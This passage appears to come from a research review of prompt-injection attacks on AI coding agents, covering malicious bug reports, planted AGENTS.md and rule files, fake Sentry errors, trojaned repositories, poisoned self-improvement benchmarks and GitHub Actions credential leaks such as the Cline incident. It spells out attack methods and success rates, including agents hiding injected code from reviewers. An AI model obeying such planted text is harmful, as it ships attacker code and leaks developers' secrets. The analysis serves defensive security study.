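GPT-5-Mini's fix rate rose from 55.3% on clean issues to 63.5% on malicious ones. The increase is unlikely to be pure chance, because the rate was between 62.0% and 64.7% for each of the five payloads. Trad and colleagues think the malicious issues helped the model by adding concrete requirements and implementation hints, which the original reports often lack.

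A more specific explanation may be that the malicious issues help agents find the bug. Each issue asks for the payload to be connected to the function that the project's real fix changes most, which is probably where the bug is. Finding the right function is a large part of fixing a bug in an unfamiliar repository, and a weaker model has more to gain from the hint. A real attacker would not have the fix and might point to the wrong function.

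The hint may also have concealed some harm to the other two models, which lost about three points each and might have lost more without it. Trad and colleagues did not separate the effects of the hint and the payload by testing the issues with the hints but without the payload. Still, the results show that a malicious request doesn't have to make the repair harder.

### What the filtering does to the results

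Every issue in SWEADV had already worked once as an attack on mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The injection success rates of 75–82% are therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker's first draft would succeed. SWExploit was also markedly less successful without its refinement stage.

Filtering doesn't make the test unrealistic, since an attacker could also refine an issue privately before submitting it. The relevant measure for such an attacker is how often an issue that works on one model also works on another, and in SWEADV this happened about three times in four.

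The trial runs and the real experiment both used mini-SWE-agent, so they showed transfer only between models. Other agents have different instructions and tools, so an issue refined on one agent may work less well on another.

### The rerun of SWExploit

Trad and colleagues also ran SWExploit's issues on their three models. The attack success rate was 18.8% with GPT-5-Mini, 23.2% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 26.4% with DeepSeek-R. In the original study, Chen and colleagues flagged a payload in 69–83% of all patches.

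Chen and colleagues used a looser definition, which explains part of the gap. They triggered the payload in only 13–54% of patches. The rerun used SWEADV's stricter check, so its results should be compared with this lower range, and the two overlap.

Only the command-execution issues were SWExploit's originals, and those had been refined on other models. The issues for the other four payloads were reconstructed and never went through SWExploit's refinement. The low rates could reflect poor transfer, poor reconstruction or both, and the combined figures don't show which.

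The tasks may also be easier than is typical. Trad and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite for which enough published material was available. Their models fixed about 95% of these bugs, with or without the attack, while the agents in the original study had fixed at most 53% of the tasks in that benchmark. Trad and colleagues attribute the higher fix rates to easier tasks. All of the roughly 340 patches with a payload also passed their tests, although at a failure rate of 5%, about 17 should have failed. Either the tests for these tasks are unusually easy to pass, or the count left out some patches that failed.

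Given these problems, the rerun is weak evidence that SWExploit's original results were exaggerated. It is also weak evidence that SWEADV's issues are more effective, because only the SWEADV issues went through a trial in their final form.

### Claude Opus 4.5

Trad and colleagues also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. To save money, they gave it only the 206 issues that had misled all three other models. Opus 4.5 fixed the bug in 98.1% of these cases, injected the payload in 86.4%, and did both in 85.4%.

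The last figure covers only 206 issues, or 27% of the benchmark, which the researchers chose because the attack had worked so well on them, so it doesn't measure the model's general attack success rate. These issues are probably also easy to fix. The three models' injection success rates imply that all three produced a payload on at least 249 issues. Since only 206 were chosen, this suggests that the patches also had to pass the tests, which would explain why Opus 4.5 fixed nearly every bug.

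Opus 4.5's attack success rate on all 750 issues could be anywhere from 23% to 96%. It produced a passing patch with a payload for 176 of them. The lower figure assumes it would have resisted every issue it did not see, and the higher assumes the attack would have succeeded on all of those. Even 23% is high enough to matter, because one merged payload may be all an attacker needs. The experiment shows that a much more capable model did not reliably resist issues that had misled weaker ones.

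### Are models that follow instructions better easier to mislead?

Trad and colleagues also suggest, based on the Opus 4.5 result, that better coding models might be easier to fool because they are better at following instructions, including malicious ones. *Silent Egress* (2026) makes the same argument about injected text in general, pointing out that a model that followed instructions perfectly would also carry out injected ones exactly as written. Its experiments used a small open model, so they don't test the argument on larger ones.

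The Opus 4.5 experiment can't support the claim because all 206 issues had already misled each of the other three models. Their injection rate on this set was therefore 100% by construction, and Opus 4.5 could only match that rate or fall below it. Opus 4.5 left out the payload in 28 cases.

The results for the full benchmark don't support it either. MiniMax-M2.5 fixed the most bugs on clean issues and had the lowest injection success rate, while GPT-5-Mini fixed the fewest and had the highest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and fix rates also depend on skills other than following instructions. In SWExploit's results, the share of patches with a payload was roughly the same regardless of how good the model was at repair.

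Research on other kinds of prompt injection covers more models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if it caused a harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability.

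*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, found no steady trend among OpenAI's models. Attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. Size also explains little among small open models. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model and 42.5% on a 14-billion-parameter one, but 27.1% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that did about as well on the legitimate task.

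*INFUSE* also shows that a model can resist injection and still lose accuracy. Attacks compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the model's success rate on the user's own task fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. The models in SWEADV, by contrast, kept their accuracy while they wrote the payload.

These studies are imperfect evidence about malicious bug reports. In many of their attacks, the injected command has nothing to do with the user's task, so a model can learn to ignore it without becoming less useful. But an agent that ignores the requirements in a bug report will fix fewer bugs, so to resist an attack it has to notice that one requirement makes no sense for the software or would make it unsafe. Better instruction-following doesn't help it do that and may well hurt, whereas a better understanding of code and security should help. New models tend to improve at all of these together,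 so the net effect is hard to predict. A fairer test would run all 750 issues on several models from the same family and measure instruction-following separately.

### The newest models

As of autumn 2026, there seem to be no published results for malicious issues on models released since mid-2026. Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.5 with several newer versions, so the 85.4% figure was measured on an old model as well as on a selected set of issues.

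Researchers have tested whether some of the newer models write insecure code when there is no attacker. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines whether agents copy insecure patterns from the surrounding code. Its C and C++ tests cover Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3. A task counted as a success if the project built and a known exploit for the flaw no longer worked. All five models did worse when the surrounding code was insecure than when it was secure.

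Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, the first three of these models to be tested on web back ends, showed a similar pattern. A general instruction to follow good security practice made the code they wrote from scratch substantially more secure, a more encouraging result than Zhao and colleagues got from their hints to Claude Sonnet 4. The newest models still take both good and bad security cues from what they read. These results don't show whether the models would also add a specific payload because a bug report asked for it, but running SWEADV on them could.

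## Instructions hidden in repository files and tool outputs

An attacker can also influence a coding agent without writing its task. The agent gets much of its input while working, by opening files, running the project's code, reading the errors and querying outside services. This text is usually meant for someone else, such as a developer installing the project or an engineer investigating a crash. But if it contains a setup step or a suggested fix, the agent may carry it out, because following such instructions is often what its user needs.

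Some of these texts carry more authority than others. An attacker who can change an instruction file such as AGENTS.md can give orders openly. A README file, which introduces a project, or an error log normally only provides information, so an attacker who writes there has to make the request look like a sensible part of the task.

### NVIDIA's attack on Codex through a dependency

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's AI Red Team got OpenAI's Codex to add unwanted code to a program. The team wrote a small Go program that prints "Hello, World!" and a malicious library that stood in for a compromised dependency. The user then asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI", and Codex started work in a new, isolated environment with the agent's internet access switched off.

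The attack went as follows:

1. The build step ran the malicious library.
2. The library checked whether it was running inside Codex. Anywhere else, it behaved normally.
3. Inside Codex, it wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project.
4. Codex found the file, treated it as the project's instructions and put a five-minute delay at the start of the program.
5. Codex also added a comment asking any model that summarised the change to leave out the delay.

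The comment was there because a second model writes the pull request summary. That model reads the first agent's output, so the attacker can try to influence both with one file. The red team had also instructed Codex to leave the delay out of its own descriptions and describe the change in the words of the user's original request.

This demonstration tested whether an agent would write injected code into the software. NVIDIA describes a single scenario and gives no success rate. The payload was easy to notice because anyone who started the program would have waited five minutes for a greeting. The file also contained an instruction to ignore the user's request, so an agent that obeyed it fully would have left the old greeting in place. A real attacker would probably choose a less noticeable payload and let the agent finish its task, as in the attacks through bug reports.

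According to NVIDIA, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. The red team concedes part of this, because its attacker must already be able to run code in the build environment. Someone with that access could edit the program's source files directly or put the delay in the library, which the finished program calls anyway.

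However, the attack changes where the damage can end up. In an isolated environment without internet access, a malicious library has little to steal and no easy way to send it out. But the pull request leaves that environment, and once someone merges it, the injected code is part of the project. The code would stay there even if the developer later removed the library, and it could reach users even if the library was only a testing tool that the project never shipped.

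A library could also do this by editing the source files itself, but its author would have to work out in advance where to put the payload in each project. With an instruction file, the attacker can leave that to the agent, which also writes the explanation reviewers read. Developers who use agents expect to see changes they didn't write, so an extra one may attract less attention, though NVIDIA did not test this on reviewers. OpenAI seems right about who can carry out the attack, but its conclusion probably understates how hard the result could be to notice and undo.

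### Rule files copied from the internet

Attackers can also get text into an instruction file without compromising a dependency, because developers copy these files from public collections. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a copied file contains one extra instruction. They built AIShellJack, a program that automates such attacks, and gave it 314 payloads. The payloads describe actions on a Linux machine, such as searching for passwords or creating a user account, and cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use.

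The researchers tested 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot and let both run commands without asking for approval. They placed the payloads in five rule files, paired each file with a suitable open-source project, and asked the editor to refactor the project (reorganise its code without changing what it does) according to the rules.

The main results measure how often the editor ran a command matching the payload. When Cursor chose its own model, this happened in 66.9–84.1% of attempts, depending on the project. Liu and colleagues also compared editors and models on one TypeScript project. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the attack succeeded 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded 41.1% of the time in Copilot, the lowest rate in the study. The paper reports both 73.9% and 76.8% for Gemini in Cursor.

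An attack could count as successful even if the command matched only part of the intended action. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. The automatic classification was correct in 99.1% of them, and 89.6% of the successful attacks carried out the whole action, so the loose definition inflates the rates only a little. Letting agents run commands without approval probably matters more, because a developer reviewing each command might have stopped some of the attacks.

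In a smaller test with 20 of the payloads, the user's request made little difference. Between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded with each of five requests, including one that only asked for a new README and did not mention the rules. The wording of the planted instruction mattered much more. Two of the five versions succeeded once or not at all, so the editors did not execute everything in the file.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether blocking the terminal would stop the attack. They changed the planted instruction to make the agent put the command in the project's main source file. The malicious code appeared in the project in 277 of 314 attempts (88.2%). This test measured whether the code was written into the software, where it can run later when a developer starts the program.

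The 88.2% rate is higher than any of the rates for commands, so the editors seem to have been at least as likely to write an attacker's command into a program as to run it. The researchers did not report whether the agent also completed the refactoring or whether the project still worked, so this rate is more comparable to Trad and colleagues' injection success rate than to their attack success rate.

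### False error reports and misleading documentation

Attackers can also plant instructions in tool outputs, sometimes without access to the repository or its dependencies. Sentry, for example, collects error reports from running software. An application needs a key, called a DSN, to submit a report, and on a website this key is in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Sentry treats the key as public because the key only lets people send reports, not read them. Anyone who finds it can therefore report an error that never happened.

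Tenet Security, an AI agent security company, used this in an attack it calls "agentjacking". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the attacker submits a false error containing text that looks like Sentry's own repair advice. Later, a developer asks a coding agent to fix the project's unresolved Sentry errors. The agent retrieves them through MCP, treats the attacker's text as Sentry's advice and runs the recommended command with the developer's privileges.

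Tenet claims an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The figure measures commands run on the machine, not code written into the software. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes it to controlled tests, while Infosecurity Magazine reports it alongside Tenet's claim that it confirmed the attack on more than 100 real targets. Neither article gives the number of attempts or separate rates for each agent. Tenet also has a commercial interest in the problem, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

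Tenet also found valid keys for 2,388 organisations. A valid key lets an attacker submit a false error, but the attack works only if the organisation has connected an agent to Sentry and a developer asks that agent to deal with the error.

According to The Next Web, Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". It added a filter that blocks one particular string, which an attacker could avoid by using a different payload. Sentry's broader position has some merit, because code in a visitor's browser can't keep a key secret and genuine error messages may contain text that strangers typed. Sentry could mark more clearly which text came from outside, but wording had more influence than labels in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

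An attacker could also use a false error to request a change to the code, much as Przymus and colleagues did with false bug reports. Tenet's 85% figure does not measure how often this would work.

Documentation can mislead agents in a similar way. Researchers demonstrated this twice in 2026, both times getting agents to run commands on the machine rather than write code into the software. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes how 0DIN, Mozilla's security research network, used ordinary-looking setup instructions to make an agent give an attacker control of a developer's machine. In the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, researchers got Claude Code and Codex to run a malicious program while the agents were reviewing the security of an outside library.

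A project's own maintainer may plant the instruction. AI Now Institute cites jqwik, a Java testing tool whose maintainer added an instruction for coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. Checking who wrote the file would not have caught the instruction, because the maintainer was allowed to edit it.

### Malicious code that the agent runs

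An attacker who can change a repository's code may not need to give the agent any instructions. When the agent runs tests to check its work, any malicious code those tests call runs too. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built TrojanForge, a system to automate this kind of attack.

TrojanForge starts with a clean repository and a realistic development task. It runs the target agent on the task to find which parts of the code the agent will cause to run, and hides a payload in one of them. It then gives the altered repository to the agent. If the agent notices the payload, TrojanForge tries again with a different disguise. It tries up to four versions in each of three rounds.

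Yang and colleagues collected 136 repositories in nine programming languages and assigned 34 to each of four agents. They tried four payloads, which sent secrets to the attacker, deleted files, replaced security settings or planted a backdoor. An attack counted as successful if the payload took effect during the task and the agent did not detect it. A program checked whether the payload had taken effect, for instance by looking for the stolen secrets in the attacker's mailbox.

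| Agent and model | Secrets sent | Files deleted | Settings replaced | Backdoor planted | All payloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's agent, V4-Flash | 76% | 44% | 85% | 94% | 75.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Luna | 45% | 85% | 65% | 97% | 73.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 41% | 44% | 74% | 100% | 64.7% |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 | 61% | 45% | 94% | 91% | 73.8% |

Overall, the attack succeeded in 384 of 536 cases, or 71.6%. All of these figures, including those for the backdoor, measure how often malicious code ran on the machine. The hidden code created the backdoor when the agent ran the project, by altering the files that control logins and permissions. The model did not write the backdoor into the software.

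The backdoor rates are less alarming than they look, because an attacker who can already change the repository could put the backdoor in those files without an agent's help. Leaking secrets is more serious, since it gives the attacker something that write access to the code alone does not.

A human developer who ran the same tests would also have triggered the payload, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how often people would notice it first. Their study mainly shows that agents often fail to recognise malicious code before running it, at least when an attacker can keep adjusting the disguise. Against DeepSeek's agent, a single attempt with code placed at a random location stole secrets in only 2.9% of cases and never deleted files, though some of the randomly placed code may never have run.

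The researchers then tried the 384 successful repositories on other combinations of agent and model. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 ran malicious code on the machine for 25.5% of them, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 63.5%. As in SWEADV, every attack had already worked once, so the rates measure only how well successful attacks transfer.

Yang and colleagues found that changing the model in the same harness moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness around the same model moved it by at most 9.1 points. They conclude that the model matters more than the harness for security. In the AIShellJack results, however, Cursor and Copilot differed by about 17 points when both used the same Claude model and by more than 30 when both used the same Gemini model.

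The two studies used different attacks and tools from different years. Yang and colleagues also made all four harnesses use the same tool protocol, which may have removed some of the differences between them. Their result is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but weaker evidence that the harness doesn't matter.

### Instructions that outlast the session

An instruction file can affect every later session in a project, whereas a false error report affects only the sessions in which an agent retrieves it. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the new AGENTS.md file was untracked, meaning that version control was not recording it. The file would probably have disappeared with the isolated environment, although the library could write it again at the next build. On a developer's own machine, it would remain in the project folder. If someone committed it to the repository, it could influence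 the agents of everyone who worked on the project. NVIDIA describes only one task, and Liu and colleagues started a new editor session for every test, so neither measured how long a planted instruction keeps working.

Self-modifying agents can create the same problem for themselves, because they rewrite their own instructions or tools. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studies whether an attacker could exploit this. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about a compromised compiler (a compiler is a program that turns source code into runnable software). The compromised compiler inserts a backdoor into other programs and into new versions of itself, so recompiling it from clean source code doesn't remove the backdoor.

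The agents that Roesner and Kohno tested improve themselves by attempting a benchmark, examining the results and changing their own tools or prompts to score higher. The attacker supplies the benchmark but can't alter the agent or its model. In the main experiment, the agent had to write code that fetched data over HTTPS, which uses certificates to confirm that a server is genuine. The servers in the poisoned benchmark had certificates that failed this check, so the agent could pass only by turning the check off. Developers sometimes do this for an internal server, but if an agent does it everywhere, an attacker can impersonate the servers its software connects to.

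After each agent had modified itself several times, the researchers gave it ten ordinary tasks, three times each. None of the tasks required turning off the check. The table shows how many of each agent's 30 solutions contained code that turned it off anyway.

| Agent and model | Unsafe solutions, first run | Unsafe solutions, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered prompt), gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
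| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered prompt), Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered prompt), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | no second run |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Agents that had trained on a clean version of the benchmark never turned the check off, so the poisoned tasks caused the change.

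Roesner and Kohno have not shown that their attack works on the published version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its original prompt steers it towards general improvements and away from fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it did not build the kind of tool that the attack needs. They rewrote the prompt to see whether the rest of the attack would work, but their attacker could not make that change. They did not need to change the prompts of the other two agents.

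Even with the new prompt, the attack failed with two of the three models. In one run, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that turned off the check by default, but never used it. Sonnet 4.5 built only tools that were safe by default, although it wrote unsafe instructions for itself in both of the other agents. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, three LLM reviewers also examine each proposed change, but they let the unsafe instructions through. In the runs with Qwen, the reviewers treated turning off the check as a way to raise the score.

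The type of flaw also mattered. Early attempts to teach agents to leave out access checks or add a backdoor had little success, possibly because these flaws required custom code rather than a common programming habit. In a later benchmark, agents were taught to skip the signature check on JSON Web Tokens, which websites often use to confirm who a user is. Unsafe code appeared in 43 of 48 solutions from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 15 from the Self-Improving Coding Agent and 35 from Hyperagents.

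All the tasks in each poisoned benchmark encouraged the same flaw, which gave the agents a strong reason to adopt it. A real attacker might prefer to hide a few such tasks in a large, normal benchmark, but Roesner and Kohno did not test whether that would be enough. They also note that ordinary code review would easily catch agents that turn off certificate checks so openly.

Removing the poisoned benchmark would not fix an agent whose contamination had gone unnoticed. The researchers took one contaminated agent of each type and let it keep modifying itself on the clean benchmark. The agents still turned off the certificate check in 28 to 30 of 30 solutions. A general security benchmark with an added certificate task still left 27 to 30 unsafe solutions. A benchmark that penalised the flaw reduced the number to 8 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and to zero for the other two, but a defender would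 need to know about the flaw to write one. Only Hyperagents deleted the unsafe instruction altogether.

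## From a GitHub issue to a merged change or a published package

Many projects run agents automatically on GitHub, where a stranger's issue can start a run with no developer present. The agent works inside the project's CI/CD system, which often holds the credentials that the project uses to change its code or release its software. An attacker may be able to ship code through such an agent even if the agent's only task is to sort bug reports.

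### How an agent runs in a GitHub job

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs jobs that each project defines in workflow files. An event such as a new issue, a comment or a pull request starts a job on a temporary machine. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes four kinds of agent that run in these jobs. Triage agents label and sort new issues, review agents comment on pull requests, CI agents run commands during builds and tests, and coding agents write changes.

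Anthropic's claude-code-action runs Claude Code in such a job. According to Microsoft (2026), the action reads the event, fetches the issue or pull request, builds the prompt, connects any outside tools and then starts Claude. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to claude-code-action in September 2026, compared with 2,200 for OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 for Google's. These counts don't show how many of the workflows accept text from strangers.

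The workflow file sets the permissions of the job's GitHub token. The agent also needs a key for its model provider, and some jobs hold other credentials as well.

| What a job may hold | What it is for | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Token that can write code | Committing fixes | Change the project's code |
| Token that can write issues | Labelling and answering reports | Edit or delete other people's issues |
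| Key for the model provider | Running the agent | Use the model at the owner's expense |
| Publishing token | Releasing new versions | Publish an altered version |
| Access to the build cache | Reusing files from earlier jobs | Plant files that a later job will run |

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that claude-code-action by default uses a token with read and write access to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. Only people with write access to the repository are supposed to be able to start the action. A project can lift this restriction, and has good reason to for a triage agent, because most bug reports on a public project come from outsiders. Anthropic's documentation calls the option a significant security risk.

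As an extra safeguard, GitHub's ordinary pull request trigger withholds the repository's secrets from jobs that run on outsiders' pull requests. But a review agent needs one of those secrets, its model key, so projects that want automatic reviews may choose another trigger that supplies the secrets.

### When the agent writes the code

An attacker can use a GitHub issue to get malicious code into a project's software in two ways. The agent can write the code into a pull request that the project merges, or it can leak a credential that lets the attacker change or publish the software directly.

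Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* showed in 2025 that an issue could lead GitHub Copilot's coding agent to propose a change containing a backdoor. A maintainer normally has to assign the issue to Copilot and approve the resulting change, so they can stop the attack at either step.

Nakibly and Babo found a real attack attempt in the repository of a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. One issue asked for a new command. It also contained text that GitHub does not display, which asked for the command to secretly give the requester a million points whenever anyone used it. The attacker needed no technical exploit, although very little was at stake.

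### When the agent leaks a credential: the Cline incident

An attacker with a leaked publishing token can release a package without a pull request or review. In February 2026, someone used such a token to release an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent that developers run in their editors or from the command line.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues. Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could start this workflow by opening an issue. The workflow put the issue's title directly into the prompt and allowed Claude to run shell commands, so a stranger could write a title that made Claude run a command on the machine running the workflow.

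The maintainers had limited what the triage job could do. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, reports that the job's token could read the code and write to issues but could not push changes. But the job shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who could run commands in the triage job could plant files in that cache, and the nightly workflow would later load and run them.

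That nightly workflow held tokens for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and for two stores that distribute editor extensions. The same tokens also worked for publishing Cline's production releases. Cline required a maintainer to approve those releases, but anyone who stole a token could publish one without approval.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without a useful reply. He published it on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline had removed the workflow and begun replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone claiming to hold working credentials. Cline answered that it had replaced them all.

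On 17 February, an unknown person used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change was an extra installation step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

StepSecurity, a software security company, counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. A researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Cline's audit found no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions or unauthorised changes to its source code. An attacker could have used the same access to deliver malware, though,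 and Cline's extension had far more users, with about five million installs by the company's count.

Khan's demonstration covered less of the attack than the incident might suggest, and the evidence about the attacker has gaps too.

| Step | What Khan demonstrated | What is known about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An issue makes Claude run a command | Worked in every attempt on a copy of the repository | Probable, but Khan could not confirm it |
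| Planted files reach the nightly workflow | Described, not carried out on Cline | Suspicious failures in that workflow from 31 January to 3 February |
| The attacker obtains a publishing token | Described, not carried out on Cline | Certain for npm, because someone used the token |
| The attacker publishes an altered version | Described, not carried out on Cline | Certain, on 17 February |

Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation that used Claude Code for much of its analysis, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before he announced the flaw and used it against the triage agent. That fits the dates of the suspicious failures. In its post-mortem, Cline describes the same path but says only that an attacker could have taken it, so prompt injection is the likely but unproven cause of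 the theft.

If that account is right, the attack on the agent was command execution. No model wrote the extra installation step, and the attack didn't require Claude to have access to Cline's release process. The attacker got code into the product through a job meant to label bug reports.

Cline has since dropped its AI triage workflows and stopped using cached files in the workflows that publish releases. It has also replaced its long-lived npm tokens. Controls like this on permissions and secrets can limit the damage when an agent is misled.

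### The flaw in claude-code-action

Cline had used a setting that lets anyone start claude-code-action. Anthropic had published an example workflow with the same setting, and many projects copied it. RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, reported this to Anthropic in January 2026, along with a separate flaw in the action.

The separate flaw affected projects that had kept the restriction on who could start the agent. In one of the action's two modes, the permission check accepted any GitHub App, a kind of automated account, even one created by a stranger. An outsider's issue could therefore reach an agent with powerful credentials. RyotaK showed that text in the issue could make Claude Code reveal credentials, which an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the project's code and workflows. He published an image of a test commit made this way.

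Anthropic's own repository for claude-code-action ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action that other projects use. The workflows RyotaK reproduces would have picked up the altered code on their next run, because they don't pin the action to an exact version. RyotaK argues that every project that uses the action would have been compromised, but this is probably an overstatement, since a project can avoid later changes by pinning.

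The example workflow had a different weakness. It let the triage agent write to issues, a permission that Anthropic's documentation gave as an example of an extremely limited one. But an attacker who obtained that permission could edit a trusted user's issue before a second, more powerful agent read it. The second agent would then treat the attacker's text as the trusted user's request. As at Cline, an attacker could use a job with few permissions to reach one with many.

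Anthropic fixed the flaw in the permission check within four days. The other problems took several rounds of fixes between February and April, because RyotaK kept finding ways around the fixes. The action now rejects GitHub Apps by default and ignores issues edited after the job starts. It also keeps credentials out of the environment of the commands Claude runs. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800.

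RyotaK reports no attacks that used the flaw in the permission check, but he says attackers had exploited variants of the workflow problem before he published. He still advises projects not to let strangers start the agent. By June 2026, he had reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

### "Comment and Control" and later findings

Other vendors had similar problems. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack method called "Comment and Control", developed with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the affected products as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

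The attacker only had to write ordinary GitHub text, such as a comment or the title of a pull request. According to Digital Today, a title could make the Claude review agent run commands and reveal credentials in its report or in the job's logs. Guan recounts, in a post copied by ThreatCluster, that Google's agent posted its own model key publicly on the issue page and that Google paid a bounty of $1,337.

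The Copilot result is more informative about defences because GitHub had added three protections that operate outside the model. It filtered the agent's environment, scanned its output for secrets and restricted its network access. Guan reports that he got past all three. His results demonstrate credential theft, and whether an attacker could use a stolen credential to ship code would depend on what that credential allowed.

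Microsoft also found that claude-code-action could expose a job's secrets, including the Anthropic key. VPN Central's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets* dates Anthropic's fix to 5 May 2026. In August, researchers at the Black Hat security conference presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex as the vendors ran them in their own repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that a GitHub issue again led to the theft of GitHub and Anthropic credentials, and that Anthropic needed several patches to fix the flaw. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* notes that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when the researchers disclosed these flaws.

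### GitInject: attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues tested how much an attack's success depends on the model and on where the attacker puts the text, which can't be learned from individual flaws. They used GitInject, a program that creates a temporary GitHub repository, runs a real workflow in it, delivers an attack and checks what happened. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows built around Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, and ran each attack five times. Every vendor's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity.

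Researchers compared putting the attacker's text in the body of an issue or pull request with putting it in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the attacker added in a pull request. In the second case, the workflow downloads the proposed version of the project so that the agent can review it, and the harness loads the new file as the project's own instructions. The attacker's instructions therefore take effect before anyone has accepted the pull request.

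In one test, the attacker wrote a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret values and submitted it in a pull request. Claude flagged the flaw in a normal review. When the same pull request also included a CLAUDE.md file that listed such code as outside the reviewer's scope, Claude told the maintainers that the code was fine.

The table counts the attacks that succeeded, leaving out one that only ran up the owner's bill.

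| Model | Text in an issue or pull request | Added instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

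Across all nine models, 4 of 30 attacks through ordinary text succeeded, compared with 14 of 18 through an instruction file. In paired tests, the researchers delivered identical instructions both ways, so the difference comes largely from how the harness presents the file. The model still matters, because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks.

Two of the Claude attacks also worked in five out of five runs through an instruction file on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other code-hosting platforms. On Hugging Face, ordinary pull request text was enough to steal a token every time, though the same text failed on GitHub and GitLab.

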